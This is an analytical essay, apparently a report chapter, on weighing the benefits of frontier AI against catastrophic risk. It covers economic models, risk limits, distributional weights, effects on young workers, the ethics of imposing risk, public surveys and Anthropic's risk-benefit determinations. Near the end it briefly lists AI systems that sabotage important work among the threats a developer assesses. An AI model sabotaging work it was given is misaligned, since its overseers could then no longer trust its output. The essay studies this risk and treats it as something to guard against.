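At $0.75 million a life, the break-even probability in the first example would be 13% instead of 1%. But low spending doesn't show that lives are worth less when everyone is in danger. Chevalier suggests that the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that countries can leave the spending to others. An assessor probably shouldn't infer the value of a life from how little is spent on asteroids, but she should report how her answer changes with that value.

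### Growth against extinction

Dividing one sum of money by another also assumes that an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich society as to a poor one. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the following year, drops this assumption. He imagines a society that can run advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The society should run the AI for another year as long as

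g > δ × v

where g is the growth it brings (10%), δ is the yearly chance of extinction (1%), and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Since 10% is more than 6%, the society should start. As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from further wealth, so v rises. The society should stop when v reaches 10. If the yearly risk were 2%, it should never start, because 2% × 6 is already 12%.

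How soon v reaches 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and when γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
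| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

To see why the rows differ so much, take γ = 2. If today's consumption is 1, Jones's formula for well-being becomes

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

In Jones's example with γ above 1, well-being today is 6, death counts as 0, and no amount of wealth can raise well-being above 7. A gamble on AI therefore risks losing 6 to gain at most 1. When γ is 1, well-being has no ceiling, and enough growth can justify almost any gamble. Jones finds that implication unappealing and points out that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

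### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once, on the day it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
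| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For γ = 2, unlimited wealth would raise well-being from 6 to 7, which on its own would justify a risk of up to one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people closer to 7 anyway, and accounting for this halves Jones's cut-off to 7.1%.

Halving the death rate matters much more. It doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and an extra year of life doesn't lose value in the way that an extra dollar does. Jones discounts future years at 1% plus the death rate, which makes 2% without AI and 1.5% with it. Lower discounting makes the whole future worth more by a factor of 2/1.5, so longer lives alone justify a risk of

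1 − 1.5/2 = 25%

All the extra wealth adds only four more percentage points.

Concern for future generations makes society more cautious if AI brings only wealth. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cut-off for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% (with γ = 2). But if AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises above 90%, because all future generations would live longer too. Part of the rise comes from holding the birth rate constant, which means that longer lives also make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

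These cut-offs apply to a technology far more powerful than anything in the growth estimates discussed earlier. If we put those estimates into Jones's formula with γ = 2 and assume an immediate, permanent gain, Acemoglu's 0.66% would justify a one-time extinction risk of about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Anthropic's original estimate of about 11% would justify a risk of about 0.8%. To defend a risk of 29%, a developer would have to show that its model will help to halve the death rate, but no drug designed with AI has full approval in the United States yet.

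Jones also leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post that summarises his paper and extends his model, adds the option of a pause. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code and found that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. In his main case, society faces a one-time 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, he puts the cost of American efforts to limit covid at nearly 4% of GDP, against a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

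Since all these inputs are guesses, Jones drew them at random from wide ranges 10 million times. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it.

Jones gives no weight to future generations in his main case, so none of this depends on them. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They add that democratic governments can't base policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

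How much to spend on safety is a question about safeguards, so the right amount can be very large even if the technology fails the justification test. Spending 15.8% of a $30 trillion economy would come to about $4.7 trillion a year, well above the highest earlier estimates of AI's benefit to the United States, which were about $2 trillion. Jones doesn't compare this spending with what would be lost by doing without AI, but an assessor who accepted his figures would have to.

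### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

In Jones's model, society knows the size of the risk from the start. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the risk over time, while different sectors of the economy adopt the technology. They find that adoption should be gradual and should typically speed up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

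In a hypothetical example, a hospital can adopt AI now or wait a year until everyone knows whether the technology is dangerous. Adopting now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. But AI has a 10% chance of proving dangerous, in which case a hospital that has adopted it cannot reverse the decision and suffers damage equal to twice the technology's productivity by then.

- If productivity reaches 40, expected damage is 0.1 × 2 × 40 = 8, so the hospital should adopt now.
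- If productivity reaches 60, expected damage is 0.1 × 2 × 60 = 12, so it should wait.

A hospital that waits to adopt AI will still get the higher productivity if AI turns out to be safe, so higher productivity is no reason to hurry. But higher productivity does make it worse to be stuck with a dangerous technology. As with option value, the case for waiting depends on the damage being hard to reverse and on evidence arriving even if the hospital does nothing.

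Unregulated companies adopt AI at the wrong pace because they don't bear all of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally isn't enough. Gans (2024), who asks how fast society should adopt AI, notes that caution has drawbacks too. He cites a study in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

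### Surgery or Russian roulette?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) is much less cautious in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Everyone alive today will die without a great advance in medicine, which superintelligence might provide.

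Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only what happens to people who already exist. Suppose that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would give them 1,400. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, developing it raises their life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97%. Bostrom's simplest model gives the same figure, but he doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable, because the model leaves out who gains and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as her fiftieth. His fuller models include the falling value of extra years, discounting and progress in safety, and he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

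Even if a high risk is worth accepting, it may be better to wait. Suppose that 1% of people die each year and that the risk of catastrophe is now 20%. If deployment is delayed by a year, 1% of people lose their 80% chance of a very long life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if a year of safety research lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. For many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. That makes sense if safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. Under the justification test, a developer might therefore be justified in building a model before it is justified in releasing it.

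Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for speeding up, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A more technical objection is that the 97% depends on what medicine could achieve without superintelligence. If ordinary research would give people 200 more years instead of 40, the figure would fall to 86%. Waiting would also do less harm, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

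The largest omission is people who haven't been born yet. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left this out for length. He warns that the paper alone can't settle which timing is best. Many living people also want humanity to continue after them, and a count of their own years of life doesn't include that wish.

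Bostrom and Jones disagree less than one would expect from their headline figures, because both find that much longer lives can justify large risks. Without longer lives, Jones's cut-off with γ = 2 drops to about 5%, and Bostrom's surgery would no longer cure the disease. Acemoglu and Lensman reach a different conclusion mainly because, in their model, waiting brings information and sacrifices only the benefits of early use. Those benefits would be much larger if patients were dying during the wait, as in Bostrom's model.

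### Can the worst cases outweigh every benefit?

All the calculations so far assume a catastrophe of a definite size. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that this assumption hides the main problem. We have so little evidence about extreme outcomes that their probability may fall only slowly as they get worse. Statisticians call such a distribution thick-tailed.

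In the invented figures below, a loss of $1 trillion has a 10% chance each year. A loss ten times as large is 20 times less likely in the middle column, but only five times less likely in the right-hand column.

| Size of loss | Expected loss, thinner tail | Expected loss, thicker tail |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| $100 trillion | $25 billion | $400 billion |
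| $1,000 trillion | $12.5 billion | $800 billion |
| Total if the table continued for ever | $200 billion | no limit |

With the thicker tail, each row adds more than the one above it, so the expected loss grows without limit, and a frontier model would fail the justification test however much good it did. The two columns match for losses of $1 trillion, the only ones anyone is likely to have data on.

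The main reply, from William Nordhaus and others, is that the result depends on an unrealistic assumption about very bad outcomes. In both Weitzman's model and Jones's formula for γ = 2, well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. At 1% of today's consumption, Jones's formula gives a well-being of 7 − 100 = −93, so falling that far would be more than 16 times as bad as dying. Nobody chose the formula because it describes such lives well. People also don't behave as if any outcome were infinitely bad, since they accept a small risk of death every time they cross a road.

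Once losses have an upper limit, the expected loss is finite. If no loss in the right-hand column can exceed the $80,000 trillion calculated for human extinction, the total is about $6.3 trillion a year, and half of that comes from losses at the limit. The estimate therefore still depends heavily on the chance of disasters that have never happened. Benefits can also have thick tails. A developer could claim a small chance of an unlimited good, and an assessor who accepted Weitzman's argument for harms would find it hard to object.

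### Limits that no benefit can buy out

When an assessor balances harm against benefit, a large enough benefit can justify any risk. Many safety regulators prevent this by setting a fixed limit on risk. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung collect examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

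The three researchers argue that regulators should always consider benefits when they choose a limit, even if nobody may appeal to those benefits when applying it. Under this approach, society weighs the benefits against the risks before a company has a finished model that it wants to sell.

The best argument for limits is that they are set before the company estimates its risk. A company that has already seen the estimate has a strong incentive to decide that it is acceptable. The break-even probability makes this easier, because a developer that doubles its estimate of the benefit also doubles the risk it may take. A limit doesn't change when the developer becomes more optimistic. It also makes companies act on their risk estimates and lets them find the cheapest way to comply. Limits for different dangers can use the same unit, so that companies don't spend heavily on one danger and neglect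 another.

A risk limit is only as good as the risk estimate compared with it, and estimates for frontier AI are very unreliable. A firm limit also tempts developers to understate the risk instead of exaggerating the benefit, and regulators have to decide which consequences of a general-purpose model count. For these reasons, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that risk limits inform decisions without settling them. The limits would mainly help set capability thresholds, which are levels of skill at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Testers can measure a model's skill at virology, for example, more reliably than the chance that someone will misuse it.

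It is also hard to say where the limit should be. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, existing limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. The Dutch nuclear industry uses a formula that becomes stricter as accidents get larger:

highest allowed probability of 10 × N deaths = 1 in 100,000, divided by N²

For 10 million deaths, N is one million and the limit is 10⁻¹⁷ a year, a thousand trillion times stricter than the 1% at which the first example breaks even. The formula was meant for accidents at a power station. Nobody could show that a frontier model meets this limit, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far greater than 10⁻¹⁷, so applying it would amount to a ban.

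A looser limit would be useful, but it couldn't replace the justification test. Suppose a government allows at most a 0.1% yearly chance of the $100 trillion catastrophe.

| | Benefit per year | Yearly risk | Break-even probability | Benefit exceeds harm? | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $1 trillion | 0.5% | 1% | Yes | No |
| Model B | $50 billion | 0.08% | 0.05% | No | Yes |

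It seems best to require a model to pass both tests. Society would then give up Model A and its expected net benefit of $500 billion a year. That loss may be justified when developers estimate their own benefits and most of the people at risk never agreed to that risk, but supporters of fixed limits should acknowledge the loss.

### What to do when the probability is in dispute

Experts' estimates of the risk can differ by a factor of more than a thousand. In a survey published in 2024, which Jones cites, more than 2,500 AI researchers estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, and their median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Chevalier notes that some experts think extinction from AI is as unlikely as extinction from asteroids. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that the field still lacks a stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the speed of technical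 change.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can list all the frontier AI disasters for experts to assign probabilities to, which is a more basic problem than missing data. Doctors who test a new drug, by contrast, know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often it occurs.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy borrowed from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Under the proposal, one team would write similar scenarios for AI, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Separating the teams should help prevent people who have written a vivid scenario from overestimating its probability. The method could lower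 some estimates as well as raise others, because a disaster that sounds likely in one sentence may look implausible once someone writes down every step.

Until the estimates improve, an assessor can ask how badly each decision might turn out. The table below uses the first example, in which the benefit is $1 trillion a year and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. **Regret** is how far a decision's expected value falls below that of the best decision for the same level of risk.

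| Decision | Low risk (0.1%) | Middle risk (1.5%) | High risk (5%) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | $0.5 trillion | $4 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Don't release | $0.9 trillion | 0 | 0 | $0.9 trillion |

At a risk of 5%, for example, releasing the model has an expected value of 1 − 5 = −$4 trillion, while not releasing it has a value of zero, so the regret from releasing is $4 trillion. A cautious assessor might use the minimax regret rule and choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Under this rule, she would not release the model.

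Minimax regret does not weight the columns by how plausible they are. Suppose she gives the low risk estimate an 80% chance of being right, the middle one 15% and the high one 5%. The average regret is then $275 billion from releasing and $720 billion from not releasing, so releasing is better on average. The rule is also easy to manipulate. It would favour release if the highest estimate in the table were 1.8% instead of 5%, so critics or developers could change the result by getting a single high estimate added or removed.

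A limited release may be better than either decision. Suppose that offering the models only to vetted customers keeps 40% of the benefit and 10% of the risk. Its expected value is then +$0.39 trillion at the low risk, +$0.25 trillion at the middle one and −$0.1 trillion at the high one. Its largest regret is about $0.5 trillion, the smallest of the three options. With the probabilities above, full release still has a slightly higher expected value, so the assessor must decide how much expected value to give up for a smaller loss if the risk is high.

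She could also investigate which column is right. If the only choice is between full release and none, knowing the true risk in advance would be worth up to $275 billion, the average regret she could avoid. Research that only narrowed the range would be worth less, but it could still justify a delay if a few months of testing would distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 5% one.

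## Does it matter who gains and who bears the risk?

So far, a gain of $100 has counted the same whoever receives it, and one person's gain could cancel another person's loss. The usual defence of this approach, which is standard in cost-benefit analysis, is the **compensation test** that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, even if they actually pay nothing.

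Suppose a model lets 1,000 consultants earn an extra $3,000 a year each, and costs 1,000 call-centre workers $1,000 a year each. The consultants could pay the workers $1 million a year to cover their losses and still be $2 million better off. If they did, nobody would be worse off and few people would object. But the change passes a net-benefit test even if the consultants pay nothing and the workers are left poorer.

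Economists defend the test by arguing that governments can redistribute money separately, through taxes and benefits, and that people who lose from one change will probably gain from another. Both defences are weaker for AI than for a new road. American taxes and benefits do little for a call-centre worker in Manila who loses their job to AI, and the same people could lose each time a better model comes out.

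### Weighting the gains of poorer people

An assessor can instead give more weight to gains and losses that affect poorer people, because an extra dollar matters more to them. A common formula for such a **distribution weight** is

weight = (average income / person's income)^γ

Here γ measures how fast extra money loses value, as in Jones's model. When γ is 0, everyone has a weight of 1, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the average income is $60,000, the consultants earn $150,000 and the call-centre workers earn $30,000.

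| γ | Consultants' weight | Workers' weight | Consultants' gain | Workers' loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | +$2.0 million |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2 | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | −$0.8 million |
| 2 | 0.16 | 4 | $0.48 million | $4.0 million | −$3.5 million |

The verdict changes once γ is above about 0.7. If the consultants actually paid the compensation, the model would pass at any value of γ.

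A weight of 1 for everyone is a political choice, so leaving out weights does not answer critics' objection that weights bring politics into a technical calculation. Assessors also already depart from equal weights when they value lives. The calculations in the last section valued every death at $10 million, even though a rich person would pay more than a poor one to avoid the same risk. It seems reasonable to publish the result both with and without weights, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on them.

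### Who gains from chatbots?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed American AI users on how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month. The median valuation was $9.40 higher for men than for women and $19.40 higher for Asian users than for white users. It also rose by about $6 with each standard deviation of age. These comparisons hold other characteristics constant, including how often people use AI.

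Adjusting for usage hides part of the inequality, because people who use AI less also gain less from it. After adjusting only for demographic characteristics, women were 11 percentage points more likely than men to accept a given offer. Adjusting also for how often people used AI, and what for, reduced the difference to 6.5 points. Higher earners valued AI more than lower earners, as did city dwellers compared with people living elsewhere and Black users compared with white users, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for usage. A college degree made no significant difference either way.

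Because the amount users would accept to give up chatbots is only weakly linked to income, poorer users probably gain more well-being from them. If someone on $25,000 a year and someone on $150,000 both want $50 to give up their chatbots, the $50 matters more to the poorer person. Distribution weights would therefore increase her share of the benefit. However, the survey excluded people who had never used AI, and their direct benefit is zero.

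The survey also covered only the United States, and a worldwide assessment would need similar figures from poorer countries. Weights could matter a great deal in such an assessment. For example, if a farmer who earns $2,000 a year would give up her chatbot for $3 a month, and an American who earns $60,000 would give up his for $60, the American's unweighted benefit is 20 times the farmer's. When γ is 1, the farmer's weight is 30 times the American's, so her weighted benefit is 1.5 times his.

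### Who loses?

The clearest candidates so far are young people looking for office jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore

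1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

below where it would be if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and base pay hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks and did not appear where they mainly use it to assist their own work.

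Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation roughly halves their estimate, although this may remove some of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the payroll data, but by only 2 points in a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services.

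### Is remote work to blame instead?

Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring, because AI and working from home affect largely the same jobs. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to both AI and remote work, and electricians near the bottom. When the researchers looked only at AI, it seemed to lower the junior share of new hires by about 5 percentage points more in one occupation than in another two standard deviations less exposed. Looking only at remote work gave a similar result. When they estimated both together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often so much that it could be zero.

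This is plausible because junior staff need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder from home. If a company expects juniors to take up more of its managers' time and learn more slowly, it has less reason to hire them. The timing also fits, since junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. In a separate study described by Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask finds that new workers in jobs exposed to remote work earn less than others, and finds no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

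But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell only from 18% to 15%. They also found the pattern in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Using a method as close as possible to Lambert and Schindler's, they still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in junior hiring, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and judged seniority by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and judged it by age. Adjusting for remote work, education and interest rates together reduces the payroll estimate to 8%, which is no longer statistically significant.

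Both causes may contribute. Forked Lightning argues that remote work broke office jobs into pieces that AI could then take over. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects from AI, and their data end in 2025, while the payroll gap was still widening in 2026. For now, an assessor could reasonably estimate the harm to young workers as a range that starts at zero.

Even a government that wanted to compensate these workers would struggle to identify them. If employment had kept pace, young people would have 100 jobs in exposed occupations for every 81 they have now, but nobody knows who would have held the other 19. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a similar difficulty with chemicals. If exposure to a substance raises the leukaemia rate among 1,000 people from 1.0% to 1.5%, it causes about five of the fifteen cases, but doctors can't tell which five. A payment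 to all young jobseekers would reach the right people, but also many who lost nothing.

### Imposing a risk of death without consent

Money can compensate for a lost salary but not for a death. Hansson objects to weighing total benefits against total risks because this lets a large enough gain to some people justify any harm to others.

In Hansson's example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only person able to repair the leak, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or she can release the gas outside, where each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if she sends the repairman and 10 if she doesn't, so adding up the risks favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and violate his rights.

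Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though competing considerations can override it. He then asks when someone may impose a risk on another person, and improves his answer in steps.

| A risk to her is acceptable only if… | Problem |
|---|---|
| somebody gains more than the risk costs | She can be sacrificed for strangers |
| she herself gains more than the risk costs her | She could stop strangers from driving in her town |
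| she gains more, either directly or from a system in which several people accept the same risk | It allows driving, but not exchanges of different risks, such as pollution from two different factories |
| a social system of risk-taking works to her advantage | One class could take nearly all the gains while another faces nearly all the danger |
| the system works to her advantage and is also fair | Hansson's preliminary proposal, which needs more detail |

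ICRP's justification test resembles the top row. Under Hansson's final rule, a developer would also have to give each person exposed to the risk a reason to accept it. The developer could easily do this for the man with the hospital letter. For a herder who has never used the internet, the developer would need to show that she will benefit in some other way, perhaps from cheaper medicines, and that her share is fair.

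### Doesn't everything useful put somebody at risk?

The usual reply is that nearly every useful activity imposes some risk on people who didn't agree to it. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and people who heat their homes with coal pollute their neighbours' air. If everybody could veto every risk, nobody could do much. Hansson accepts this, so he rejects a rule that would give each person a veto.

The reply shows that people at risk have no right of veto, but it doesn't show that developers may impose any risk whose total benefits are large enough. Most adults who accept the danger from other people's cars can drive too, or ride in buses and ambulances. The risk of catastrophe from frontier AI is much less mutual, because a few companies create it and the herder does nothing that puts their staff in comparable danger. Elected governments also set traffic rules, so the people at risk from cars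 have some say, at least within one country.

### What would the people at risk be owed?

Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, gives a more precise account of such complaints. Under this theory, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's complaint counts separately, so a million small inconveniences can't outweigh one death.

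*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) uses air travel as its main example. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when a piece of an aeroplane falls on his field. In the example, ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury during their life, so about ten injuries are foreseeable.

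Contractualists disagree about when to consider Jeb's complaint. The *ex ante* view considers it before the accident, when he can complain only of a tiny risk. That is less serious than what travellers would lose if flying were banned, so this view permits air travel. The *ex post* view considers it after the accident, when somebody has lost an arm, which is worse than missing a holiday. Without compensation, this view would ban air travel and many other ordinary activities, and the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford objects that avoiding every such risk would be extremely burdensome.

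Endörfer defends the ex post view and thinks compensation makes it much less restrictive. He objects that the ex ante view can't explain why Jeb is owed compensation for the arm he lost, and not merely for the small risk he faced. If losing an arm is a harm of $1 million, a one in a million risk of it is worth $1. Endörfer finds it callous that, on the ex ante view, the airlines could pay Jeb $1 in advance and owe him nothing after the accident.

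Another objection is that the ex ante view can make a killing acceptable just because nobody knows who the victim is. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either kill the hostage in the weakest box or disfigure the other 25, who would each lose a twentieth of their well-being. If you can see who is in the weakest box, both views protect that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of dying, which is a smaller expected loss than near-certain disfigurement. The ex ante view then lets the villain kill, although one hostage is certain to die. Its defenders can answer that every hostage would prefer that gamble. But the example should worry anyone who finds an AI catastrophe easier to accept because its victims can't yet be identified.

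These views would lead to very different payments for AI. In the last section's first example, frontier models bring a benefit of $1 trillion a year and could cause a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 0.1%, each of the world's 8 billion people has a 1 in 800,000 chance of dying in it. At $10 million per death, that risk is worth

$10 million / 800,000 = $12.50 a year

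The winners could pay everyone $12.50, a total of $100 billion, and keep $900 billion, so the models pass the compensation test. At the break-even probability of 1%, the payment would rise to $125 per person and use up the whole benefit.

Nobody makes such payments, and on Endörfer's view they wouldn't be enough, because people who are harmed have a claim to compensation for the harm itself. A developer could compensate the victims of a fraud, but it couldn't compensate for 10 million deaths, because the dead can't receive money and no company or insurer has $100 trillion for their families. For risks of that size, a promise to compensate can't replace prevention, such as a fixed limit on the risk or a decision by a government that answers to the people at risk.

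Future people can't agree to a risk, vote on it or sue. The compensation test can include them, since people alive today could leave them richer or healthier in return for the danger, but nobody can guarantee that they will receive these benefits. Contractualism may account for them better, because it considers the reasons anyone in a certain position would have, not the wishes of particular people. But a technology as important as AI will affect who meets whom and which children are born, so many future people couldn't say that it made them worse off, because they wouldn't have existed without it. And if a catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no future people to complain, even though many of us would consider their absence the worst part of the loss.

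### What does the public think?

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. The polling company YouGov ran it online in November and December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population.

Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer came first (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%). Respondents also saw 20 possible harms, marked the ones that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone at "somewhat worried" or above as worried. On that measure, 64% worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation.

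The 64% and the 48% don't show that fear outweighs hope. Respondents could name only three hopes but any number of fears, and a mild worry counted as much as a severe one. Answers about jobs also depend on how the question is worded. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, only 20% thought it very or somewhat likely that new technology, including AI, would eliminate their own job within five years. People can worry about other people's jobs while feeling safe in their own. That survey also covered only AI users, who may be less anxious. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all.

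In the survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. When asked to choose up to three ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm, 44% putting safety before growth and 27% slowing development for safety. Many Americans therefore seem to want companies to actually have to pay compensation, as Endörfer wants for Jeb.

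Anthropic chose the questions, although it has no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of companies like itself. The survey covers one country, and opinions may have changed since December.

Public opinion is good evidence for the parts of the justification test that depend on which harms people most want to avoid, how much inequality they will accept and whom they trust to make the decision. If only 15% of people trust AI companies to decide, a company can't claim that the public has agreed to the risks it takes. But a survey can't establish how likely a catastrophe is or whether a drug will work. It also doesn't establish consent from people who answered no or who live in countries where nobody was surveyed.

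Researchers could get closer to the test by describing a specific trade. They might ask people whether they would accept a 1 in 800,000 yearly risk of death in return for a stated chance of better cancer treatment, and then whether they would accept the same risk if the treatment went mainly to others. A large difference between the two answers would suggest that the public, like Hansson, cares about who bears the risk and not only about the total.

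## How do AI developers weigh benefits against risks today?

Anthropic publishes something close to a justification test of its own work. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, which must include a **risk-benefit determination** explaining whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. This requirement comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest.

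Anthropic's policy used to set a fixed limit on risk. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original version defined levels of capability and the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it had to pause, regardless of the benefits it would give up.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that the total danger depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. This argument concerns the good a company does by continuing, so unlike a fixed limit, it requires some account of benefits.

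### Who approves the weighing?

Anthropic's staff first estimate the risk that remains after safeguards from each of four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that sabotage important work, and AI that speeds up research enough to upset the balance of power. The staff then assess the overall risk and write the determination. The policy sets no method, unit or baseline for weighing the benefits. It also covers only catastrophic risks, so a determination can leave out fraud and lost wages, which belong in R.

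Further duties apply if Anthropic justifies going ahead by the low marginal risk of its models.

| Situation | What the report has to add | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | Nothing | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk | A comparison with competitors, how it affected the assessment, the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation | The same two people |
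| Marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead | The same additions, if the conditions in the row above also apply | The board and the Trust as well |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of the policy, and the Trust is a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The difference between "partly" and "a major role" determines who has the final say. The officer makes the judgement calls about interpreting the policy, so one of the two people who would lose sole authority probably decides whether that happens.

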